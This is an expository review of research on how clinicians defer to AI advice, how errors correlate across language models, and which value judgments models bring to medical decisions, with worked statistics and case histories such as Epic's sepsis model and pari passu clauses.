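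Nearly all of this research is on doctors. Comparable experiments with practising lawyers or auditors are hard to find, and the closest legal evidence concerns judges who see a computer-generated risk score for a defendant. In one study reviewed in *Man and machine* (2026), judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, while in other studies they often overrode it. The 70% overstates the recommendation's influence because it includes judges who would have made the same decision anyway. In a laboratory study that recorded people's predictions before and after they saw such advice, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

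### Pre-filled numbers and reasoned recommendations

A doctor can change a default tablet count in a second. She also knows that the count is ten for every patient, so it isn't based on the one she is treating. A language model's recommendation seems to take her patient into account, and to reject it she has to find a flaw in the reasons or work the case out again herself.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work.

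A suggestion can be persuasive even when it comes without reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested category for each scan, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of scans when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Adding an explanation doesn't reliably prevent these errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

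Defaults may therefore have more influence when the user thinks the software has examined the case. Doctors could read "repeat CT in 6 months" for a lung nodule either as a generic setting or as advice about the patient. If they treated it like a default tablet count, moving the default from ten months to six would bring the average scan forward by about three weeks (4 × 0.19 = 0.76 months), and most of the variation between doctors would remain. If they read it as advice about the patient, the shift could be much larger. No experiment has tested this, and the results for tablets and for diagnoses are on different scales, so there is no sound way to calculate one from the other.

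### What happens in working clinics

Doctors in real clinics seem to follow models less closely than the planted errors might suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that helps prepare patients' visits to specialists, and compared the notes of specialists who had its help with the notes of those who didn't. The two sets of notes were nearly indistinguishable, with no significant difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

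*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) also found that doctors used the model selectively, though it studied only nine primary care doctors working on written cases. The doctors used the model most for hospital and specialist problems outside their usual work. One accepted several of the tests it suggested but refused to start a thyroid drug until a second test had confirmed the diagnosis. Doctors may often need to be this selective, since earlier research cited in the paper found that models tend to recommend more tests and referrals than treating physicians do, at a higher projected cost.

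A tool can change practice without visibly affecting patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers in Kenya access to a language model inside their record software. The model reviewed their decisions. An earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), describes the model's display as a traffic light that left the final choice to the clinician. Reviewers judged the assisted clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans better documented and better designed, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients, which was not a significant difference (ReachMD).

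### From single decisions to lasting custom

The opioid trials come closest to showing a default becoming customary. In the Bronx, the median prescription at the sites with the new default fell from 15 tablets to the default of 10, compared with 12 at the other sites. The effect lasted, and the share of prescriptions for ten tablets or fewer was slightly higher between six and 18 months after the change than in the first six months. The typical prescription can therefore come to match the default even when the average moves by only a couple of tablets.

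It is less clear whether doctors formed a habit or just kept following the default on the screen. The researchers in the Bronx did not later remove the default to see whether prescribers still chose ten. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average prescription shrank by 15% in the four months after one emergency department removed a 20-tablet default, though not in every group of staff. That suggests the old number had not fully become a habit, but a before-and-after comparison at a single hospital can't rule out other causes.

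The experiments with language models are much shorter. Doctors in the Pakistani trial had 75 minutes for six invented patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used fixed written cases of this kind. People may grow more careful after a tool's error embarrasses them, or less careful after a year without an obvious mistake.

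Rejecting a planted error is also different from changing a debatable default. A doctor who knows the right diagnosis has a reason to resist a wrong one, but she has no such reason to resist a six-month scan, because six months is a good answer. The dermatologists rejected about two-thirds of the wrong answers that contradicted them, but we can't infer from that how many doctors would change six months to ten.

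Custom in the legal sense also depends on what professionals expect of one another. Neither opioid trial measured whether prescribers thought a colleague who gave 30 tablets was giving substandard care. To test whether defaults change such expectations, researchers could set different default scan intervals at different hospitals, all within the guideline, leave them in place for several years, and then ask the doctors who trained there what a competent colleague would do.

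## Whether different models make the same errors

Doctors who use different AI products may still get the same mistake from all of them, because vendors train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. If the models fail on the same cases, a lawyer who checks one chatbot's answer against another's gets less protection than she expects. A shared mistake could also become professional custom more easily, because professionals would encounter it whichever product they chose.

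Researchers have repeatedly found that models' errors overlap more than unrelated errors would. They disagree about how much of the overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions, some of which are hard for everyone.

### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models. Most of its data came from two public leaderboards that rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, supplied answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM leaderboard supplied answers from 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

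On HELM, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks would have matched 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, the average was 42% and the chance level only 13%, because most questions had nine wrong options. Almost every pair of models matched more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had failed, and measured how often the two picked the same wrong option. A 60% match rate on those questions does not mean that the models' errors had a correlation of 0.6, because the correlation depends on whether two models fail on the same questions. Suppose two models each miss 100 questions out of 1,000. If they miss the same 100, their errors have a correlation of 1, even if they never pick the same wrong option. If they have only ten missed questions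 in common, as independence predicts, the correlation is 0, even if they pick the same wrong option on six of the ten.

The 60% also includes matches that would have happened by luck. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the HELM result is

(0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.40

The Hugging Face result on the same scale is 0.34, so the two leaderboards are closer than the raw percentages suggest.

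It matters to a professional both whether two tools fail on the same questions and whether they give the same wrong answer. She can at least tell from different answers that there is a problem, but she will probably take matching answers as confirmation.

Models made more similar errors if they came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were similar in size. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their vendors and designs differed. This may be because accurate models mostly miss hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although accurate models may be more likely to choose those that are nearly right.

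Buyers can't always tell which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, yet the researchers knew of no public link between them. A firm that bought both to get independent answers would have gained almost nothing.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score résumés against job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75^20). When the firms used 20 different models, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a further simulation, where each firm could hire one person, firms made the best hires with the newest models, which were more alike than randomly selected models but also more accurate.

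### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested models on predictions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, and Spiro defined each error as

error = predicted probability − outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no)

The three models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made little difference. All three models were biased toward answering yes.

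This way of measuring errors pushes the correlation up, because both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answer 50% would have a correlation of 1 even though they share only their ignorance of the answer, since both are 0.5 too low whenever the event happens and 0.5 too high whenever it doesn't. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This suggests that the models are unusually alike only if the earlier research measured errors in the same way.

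Spiro then looked for the models' bias in human forecasts. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers. But they also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

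Spiro thinks the models learned these biases from people, through their training text. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters tended to be most biased on the same topics as the models (a correlation of 0.87), but afterwards the match disappeared. The comparison covers only five topics, so both results could be partly noise. If medical models also learned human biases, they would repeat some mistakes that doctors already make, and doctors would be less likely to notice them.

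### How the baseline changes the verdict

Whether models are too similar depends on how similar we would expect unrelated models to be. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) questions the usual answer, on the grounds that two unrelated models will both tend to pass easy questions and fail hard ones. Nikhil Garg had earlier worked on the leaderboard study, and Manish Raghavan had co-written the 2021 hiring model.

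An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two models each miss 5% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and within each kind their errors are independent. If a fifth of the questions are hard, each model misses 14% overall:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%

Both miss the same question 5.2% of the time:

0.8 × (5%)² + 0.2 × (50%)² = 5.2%

Here, differences in question difficulty fully explain why the two models err on the same questions more often than their overall error rates would predict. If each model erred on 14% of questions independently, both would err on about 2% of them (14% × 14%). Someone who didn't know which questions were hard would therefore conclude from the higher overlap that the models share a flaw.

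Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each model is. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues don't conclude that the models are independent, because their method learns which questions are hard from the models' failures. If every model fails on the same questions because of a shared flaw, the method just treats those questions as difficult. When the team analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost unrelated, and their similarity appeared only when the team added models from other companies. The paper also proves that a flexible enough baseline can account for any correlation. On Hugging Face, models grouped by developer and model family in a way that general ability did not explain, so the team concludes that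 some of the similarity there is real. They could not decide whether this was also true for HELM.

One way around the problem is to use people's judgments to determine which questions are hard. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used 1,000 pairs of sentences, and 100 people judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other. Nine models from seven families then judged the same pairs, with the answer most people had chosen counted as correct. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with the roughly 94% expected if they had erred independently, even allowing for how much people disagreed on each pair. Human disagreement explained at most 14% of this gap, so the models often failed together on questions that people did not find especially hard.

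Kohli translates the correlation into a number of independent votes, using a formula from survey statistics for n models whose errors have an average correlation r:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Nine models were worth about two. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies.

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, used a different test and reached a milder conclusion. They gave 50 models six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar, but that it was rare for all of them to fail the same person. Rewording the prompt made even a single model's answers vary. This is reassuring for someone who can apply to 50 places, because one model that gives a different answer is enough to prevent total exclusion. It's less reassuring for a patient who sees two doctors, because probably neither doctor uses that model.

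When two tools make the same error, the cause doesn't change the harm to the patient, but it does affect the remedy. If the case is hard for everyone, it may need another test or more time. If it is hard only for AI models, a doctor can catch the error. If it is hard only for one vendor's models, switching vendors will help.

### What correlation does to a second opinion

Suppose two advisers each have an error rate p, and their errors have a correlation r. Correlation compares how often both err with how often they would by chance, on a scale set by the error rate:

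r = (P(both err) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives the probability that both err:

P(both err) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The table uses the 8% error rate from the earlier example of two clinicians who share a tool. The figures are illustrations, not measurements of any medical product.

| Correlation r | Both advisers err | Second adviser errs when the first has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 36% |
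| 0.77 | 6.3% | 79% |
| 1 | 8% | 100% |

When two advisers err independently, a second opinion catches 92% of the first one's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, it catches 64%, which is still worth having, but at 0.77 it catches only 21%. The 0.77 figure comes from Spiro's forecasts, and the measure used there inflates it. Studies that mark answers right or wrong have found correlations closer to 0.3 or 0.4.

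When errors are rare, even a weak correlation between them can double how often they coincide. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives an example in which a clinician errs in 9.5% of cases and a model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would err in 0.7% of cases. In the example, both err in 1.5%, about twice as many, although the correlation between their errors is only about 0.1.

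Buying from a different vendor may lower the correlation without making shared errors much rarer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of downloadable models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose slightly. Differences in accuracy mattered at least as much. For two advisers with different error rates p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

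P(both err) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two advisers are each wrong in 8% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong in 2.8% of cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces that to 2.1%. Halving the second adviser's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.3, reduces it to 1.9%. A hospital choosing a second tool should therefore ask how accurate it is as well as who made it.

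Asking the same model again is a weaker check. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight answers to each medical question, apparently from repeated runs of one model. When all eight agreed, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three question sets, and 79% of the time on a fourth, much harder one. Telling the model to argue the other side changed none of 746 unanimous answers. On the three easier sets, showing the model documents with contrary evidence reversed 14% to 27% of the wrong unanimous answers and only 3% to 6% of the right ones. Cohen and colleagues point out that running a model again helps only if its failure was partly random.

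### Tests on medical and legal questions

Few studies measure shared errors on professional tasks, and most of those use exam questions. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published how often its clinicians and a model fail on the same cases.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), the largest medical test, compared physicians with five models, all now outdated, on 2,133 written cases. Physicians and models could each list up to five diagnoses, and they missed a case if none was correct. Physicians missed 49% of all cases, but 62% to 70% of the cases that a given model missed. Their errors therefore overlapped, though physicians still correctly diagnosed about a third of the cases a model missed.

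The five models' combined lists also included more correct diagnoses than any single model's list, so the models' errors were not all the same. Amoei and colleagues found that the models differed more from physicians than from each other, so a doctor may be a better check on a model than a second model is.

The order in which the clinician and the model give their opinions can undo this advantage. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which a model worked alongside clinicians. When the model answered after the clinician, its answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. Clinicians can defer to models too, as the trials with planted errors showed. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own view before they see the model's, and that an independent colleague settle any disagreement.

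In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context*, a smaller study using Chinese medical exams, six models all missed the same 16 questions. Their wrong answers differed on 13 of these, but on the other three all six gave the same wrong answer. Three is a small share of 16, but six unrelated models would almost never agree on that many wrong answers by chance.

*Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* gave 233 questions to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which made 5, 8 and 9 errors. Its significance tests imply that GPT-5.1 shared four of its five errors with Claude and four with Gemini, although the paper describes the models' error patterns as divergent. If the errors were independent, the expected overlap would be about 0.2 errors in each case. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the models share more errors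 than chance would predict.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 60% on HELM because it seems to count the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, which is automatically 100% when only one model fails. The paper also doesn't report how often models would agree by chance.

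In a study by Manrique and colleagues, a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, which beat 11 of the models and the average score of about 75%. They conclude that voting does not help, because the best single model scored 90.5%, but it would help a lawyer who didn't know which model was best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though a lawyer would have had to recognise the correct answer.

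The models in the Colombian test had no access to documents or search, unlike many products that lawyers use. Some of the questions that nearly all of them missed depended on a document the researchers had not supplied or on a ruling issued after the models were trained. A product that retrieves current law could avoid such errors, but several products that search the same incomplete database could share new ones.

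None of these tests covers accounting or auditing, so an auditor who wants to know whether two tools miss the same suspicious payments has to infer it from results on exam questions in other fields.

Even people who share one tool may make different errors. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which AI help during the task made participants more accurate and their remaining errors less alike. A score for common errors fell from 47 without AI to 26 with it. The tool may have corrected mistakes that many people made, while participants still used enough of their own judgment to differ on the rest.

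### Two earlier cases of a shared error

Hospitals shared a flawed model before doctors began to use chatbots. Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, supplied hundreds of hospitals with software that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The software missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis.

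The study covered one health system, so the miss rate may have differed elsewhere. But Epic had reported considerably better accuracy, and hospitals had relied on the model for years before outsiders checked it on this scale. Epic disputed the findings. In 2022 it revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. Because many hospitals used the same vendor's model, they shared its weakness, but the vendor could also send all of them a correction.

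Law firms have spread a similar problem without sharing a vendor. Government bonds have long contained a "pari passu" ("in equal step") clause, promising that the debt will rank equally with the government's other debts. In 2000, a Brussels court accepted a hedge fund's argument that this barred Peru from paying other creditors unless it also paid the fund. Many specialists thought the reading was wrong, but competing law firms kept copying the clause into new bonds. Gulati and Scott interviewed more than 100 lawyers for *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013), and many could not explain what the clause was for.

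In 2012, a US appeals court upheld an order that stopped Argentina from paying the creditors who had accepted reduced terms unless it also paid those who had refused. Argentina defaulted in 2014. That year an industry association published new contract wording that ruled out the court's reading, and many governments adopted it.

The law firms were independent and had good reason to protect their clients, but they all drafted from the same earlier contracts. A firm that changed the clause on its own would have had to explain why, and might have cast doubt on its clients' older bonds. AI drafting tools from different vendors could repeat this pattern if they are trained on the same past contracts, where a flawed clause may be far more common than its replacement.

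## The value judgments models bring to medical decisions

Models can differ in their value judgments even when they agree on every fact about a patient. If every vendor's model made the same value judgments, those judgments could become customary practice as easily as a shared error could. Researchers have started to measure these judgments, mostly with written cases.

### Where values enter a model

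Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* that human values enter a clinical model at every stage, from the choice of training data to the wording of a doctor's question. Their first example is a formula, much simpler than a language model, that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Doctors use the estimate to decide, among other things, who is eligible for a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to make the estimates more accurate, but critics objected that it could delay transplants for Black patients. A national task force then recommended a formula without race, making a value judgment about how to balance accuracy against fairness.

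Such judgments are harder to find in a language model. OpenAI used sample answers and rankings from about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on what counts as a good response. Yu and colleagues therefore ask which values a medical model reflects and whose they are.

They illustrate the problem with a 14-year-old boy who is shorter than about 90% of boys his age and has a borderline level of growth hormone. Two years of daily injections might make him 2 centimetres taller, or might do nothing. Experts disagree about which hormone level counts as a deficiency, but at least as much of the controversy is about whether the possible gain is worth the trouble. Decision analysis, a method that medicine adopted decades ago, keeps these two questions apart. In a simple version, treatment is worthwhile if

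p × G > C

where p is the probability that it works, G is the value of the extra height and C is the burden of the injections. Say everyone accepts that p is 30%. If the boy values the height at ten times the burden, he should have the injections, because 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than 1. If his doctor values it at only twice the burden, she should advise against them, because 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. They agree on the medicine and still reach opposite conclusions.

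A language model gives one recommendation without showing its values for G and C. Users can change these values, sometimes without realising it. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) describes a similar case that Isaac Kohane, a co-author of the 2024 article, presented to doctors. GPT-4 recommended treatment when told to answer as a children's hormone specialist, but gave a scientific rationale for denying care when told to answer as a health insurance representative. A doctor who assigns no role gets whatever balance the vendor's training produced.

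### Inferring values from choices

Chandak and colleagues built the most detailed test so far of that default balance. Each of its 50 dilemmas has two options that are medically reasonable and legal. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases. Physicians reviewed 110 of the drafts, rejected 60 and edited 24 of the 50 they kept. In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding on both sides of the brain and may survive with serious disabilities. The doctor must either continue intensive care, as the parents ask, or remove the breathing tube and keep the baby comfortable.

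The test covers four values from a standard framework in medical ethics:

- Autonomy is the patient's right to make informed decisions about her own care.
- Beneficence is the duty to promote her well-being.
- Nonmaleficence is the duty to avoid causing her foreseeable harm.
- Justice is the fair distribution of benefits, risks and resources among patients.

The researchers coded whether each option promotes a value (+1), violates it (−1) or leaves it unaffected (0). Subtracting one option's codes from the other's gives a difference d for each value. A statistical model then finds the four weights w that best predict a decision-maker's choices across all 50 cases:

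log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A × d_A + w_B × d_B + w_N × d_N + w_J × d_J

A further step converts the weights into percentages that add up to 100. These percentages are the decision-maker's value profile.

One of the dilemmas concerns a psychiatric hold, which means keeping a patient in hospital against her will. In the researchers' coding, beneficence and nonmaleficence favour the hold, while autonomy and justice favour letting her go. If the options differ by one step on each value, the formula simplifies to

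odds of recommending the hold = ((B × N) / (A × J))^0.262

where the letters stand for the percentages in the profile. The exponent is a scaling constant, which the researchers chose by testing the method on simulated decision-makers with known weights. Someone who weighed all four values equally would recommend the hold half the time. The physicians' combined profile implies a hold 48% of the time, so they should be almost evenly divided. GPT-5.2's profile implies 64%, and that of DeepSeek Chat, a Chinese model, implies 37%. These are predictions from general leanings, and a model's actual answer to a single case may differ.

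The coding assumes that a hold protects the patient, but whether it does is partly a question of fact. In research for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Emanuel and co-authors studied real patients in one system whom some physicians would have hospitalised and others would not. Hospitalising these patients against their will nearly doubled their risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months. A doctor who knew this might release a patient to keep her safe, but the method would count the decision as a vote for autonomy and justice. We can reliably infer values from choices only if the decision-makers hold similar beliefs about what each option will do.

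### Steady answers to divisive cases

In January 2026, the researchers gave each dilemma ten times to 12 models from 12 companies. Twenty-five US physicians answered each one once. To measure how divided the answers were, the researchers used entropy, which for two options is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of answers that favour one option. Entropy is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. The physicians' median was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. For 11 of the 12 models the median was zero, so in at least half the cases these models recommended the same option every time.

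These figures don't show that models are more rigid than individual doctors, because the models' figure measures whether one model gives the same answer each time, while the physicians' figure measures whether 25 people agree. Each physician might have been just as consistent if the researchers had asked again. But the models were almost as consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most as on the others, so a consistent answer doesn't mean that a case is clear-cut.

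When the researchers retested ten of the models without telling them to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options, so the instruction did not produce the models' consistency. Fewer than 9% of answers changed when the cases were paraphrased, compared with 3% when the wording stayed the same.

The models' explanations were more balanced than their choices. On average they mentioned 86% of the values at stake, with both sides of each dilemma counting equally, but they devoted more space to the side they recommended. A doctor could read a balanced discussion of a hold and not realise that the model almost always recommends the same side.

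### How models compare with physicians

Chandak and colleagues also compared each model's value profile with the combined profile of the 25 physicians. Eight models were within the distance that covered 95% of individual physicians. GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro were further away. These four gave autonomy 6.1% to 12.8% of the weight, while the physicians gave it 43.7%. The table shows the combined profile and five of the models.

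| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians combined | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

The physicians differed so much that it was easy to fall within their range. One gave autonomy 17% of the weight and another gave it 81%. The models leaned the same way on this one value. All 12 gave it less weight than the physicians' combined profile did, and six gave it less than any single physician. The average across the models was about 16%.

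Across all four values, though, the models varied. The researchers measured the distance between two profiles on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Pairs of models were 0.100 apart on average and pairs of physicians 0.114, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few participants, the models could be considerably less diverse than physicians or somewhat more diverse.

The models looked more alike in what they recommended. Pairs of models chose the same option in 60% to 92% of cases, compared with 38% to 82% for pairs of physicians. Models can rank the four values differently and still agree on most cases, because different priorities often lead to the same choice. The comparison may overstate the models' agreement relative to the physicians', since it uses each model's majority answer over ten attempts but only one answer from each physician.

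The results are evidence against a market-wide monoculture of values, in which every vendor's model would influence medical decisions in the same direction. A hospital that found GPT-5.2 too ready to override patients could have chosen Gemini 3 Pro. But it would then use that model for all its patients, so the deployment monoculture that Chandak and colleagues warn of can arise even in a varied market. And if most models undervalue autonomy, switching vendors would only partly correct the problem.

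### How reliable the profiles are

The physicians were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, and may not represent American doctors. They also had to pick one of two options, whereas on a ward they could talk to the family, ask a colleague or find a compromise. GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, drafted the cases and their value codes, although physicians revised the codes in 18 of the 50 cases. OpenAI paid for part of the research.

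The results depend a good deal on how the cases are coded. Eight physicians coded the cases again without seeing the original codes, and two physicians gave the same code only 59% of the time. With the new codes, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and two kept the same order of all four values. The models' distances from the physicians changed less. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large remained the closest, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest. The evidence that GPT-5.2 was unusual compared with these physicians is therefore stronger than the evidence that it put beneficence first.

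A different statistical method raised the physicians' estimated weight on autonomy to 55.8% and suggested that four more models, including Claude Opus 4.5, probably fell outside the physicians' range. So the finding that most models resemble an ordinary physician depends partly on the method.

Profiles also go out of date. In July 2026, the researchers gave the same cases to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave autonomy a weight of 12.0%, about double GPT-5.2's, and gave justice less than half the weight GPT-5.2 did. Its majority recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases, and the newer model fell just inside the physicians' range.

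### When patients say what they want

A model's default leaning matters less if the model abandons it once a patient states a preference. Basu (2026) tested this in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* with four models and two cases, a cancer patient and a patient with chest discomfort. Each case included either no stated preference or one of 12, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5.

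Without a stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.0, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 2.0. Basu then measured how far each statement moved the rating, as a share of the largest possible move:

sensitivity = |rating with preference − rating without| / 4

The average shift in advice ranged from 0.13 for Gemini to 0.27 for DeepSeek, or roughly half a point to one point on the five-point scale. DeepSeek's advice always moved in the direction the patient's wishes implied. Claude's and GPT-5.2's did so 75% of the time, and Gemini's 62.5%. In every trial with a stated preference, all four models reported that they had acknowledged it, so a doctor can't tell from that acknowledgement whether the patient's wishes changed the advice.

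The index somewhat understates how responsive the models were. A model that starts at 2 can move only one point towards caution, so its sensitivity to a patient who wants less treatment can't exceed 0.25. Not every preference should change the advice, either, since some medical tests are worth doing for nearly anyone with chest discomfort. The study, which Basu presents as a pilot, also ran each test only once, and no clinician checked the models' ratings.

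Chandak and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger set of cases. They reversed phrases that carried a value, for instance by making a patient prefer the treatment she had refused in the original version. The three models they tested this way gave the same recommendation as before in 77% of trials, though they changed it far more often than after a paraphrase. Some of the reversed phrases concerned values other than the patient's wishes, so this figure doesn't directly measure how often models overrule patients.

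Doctors may be able to correct a default with better instructions, but the results are unpredictable. Basu told GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering, which made it slightly less responsive to them. Telling it to score each treatment against those values raised the share of moves in the right direction from 50% to 62.5%, though the gain could be due to chance. Kohane gave models examples of his own decisions about which of two patients to see first. According to Harvard Magazine, GPT-4 then agreed with him more often, but Claude agreed with him less.

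### Trade-offs inside a clinical score

Not every value judgment looks like an ethical dilemma. People with type 1 diabetes often wear a sensor that tracks their blood sugar, and doctors summarise the readings to judge how well treatment is working. The simplest summary is the share of time spent in a healthy range. The Glycemia Risk Index, which researchers developed with clinicians, also considers what happens outside that range:

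index = 3.0 × very low + 2.4 × low + 1.6 × very high + 0.8 × high

Each term is the percentage of time at that level, and a higher total is worse. A patient who is in range 80% of the time and mildly high for the other 20% has an index of 16. If she were instead mildly high for 10% and mildly low for 10%, her index would be 32. The index counts an hour of mildly low sugar as three times as bad as an hour of mildly high sugar. That ratio reflects how the clinicians weighed the sudden collapse that low sugar can cause against the damage from high sugar, most of which happens over years.

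In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models compare pairs of invented patients and ranked the patients by the models' choices. The newer models' rankings were closer than the older models' to a blood glucose index that came from clinicians. Because clinicians were the source of the index, this gives some support to the view that models are converging on good defaults. But when the researchers varied the patients' glucose readings slightly, some models weighed mild lows against mild highs differently from the index. A hospital that checked only the overall agreement would miss this difference, and a model that gave less weight to lows might favour more insulin.

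### When to send a patient to hospital

A tool that advises people how urgently they need care has to trade missed emergencies against needless trips. If a missed emergency is M times as bad as a needless trip, the tool should send a patient to hospital when her chance p of having an emergency satisfies

p > 1 / (1 + M)

The threshold is about 9% when M = 10 and about 2% when M = 50. A patient with a 5% risk would stay at home under the first setting and go to hospital under the second, although both settings use the same estimate of her risk.

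In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a service that OpenAI had launched for the public that January. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's sex and race, which produced 960 answers. Of these, 64 concerned clear emergencies, either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In 33 of the 64 (51.6%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In a separate check with strokes and three other textbook emergencies, it never recommended waiting.

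Cases in which physicians accepted two levels of urgency show more about ChatGPT Health's priorities than errors do, such as advising someone with ketoacidosis to wait. When either a visit within two days or an immediate trip to hospital was acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time.

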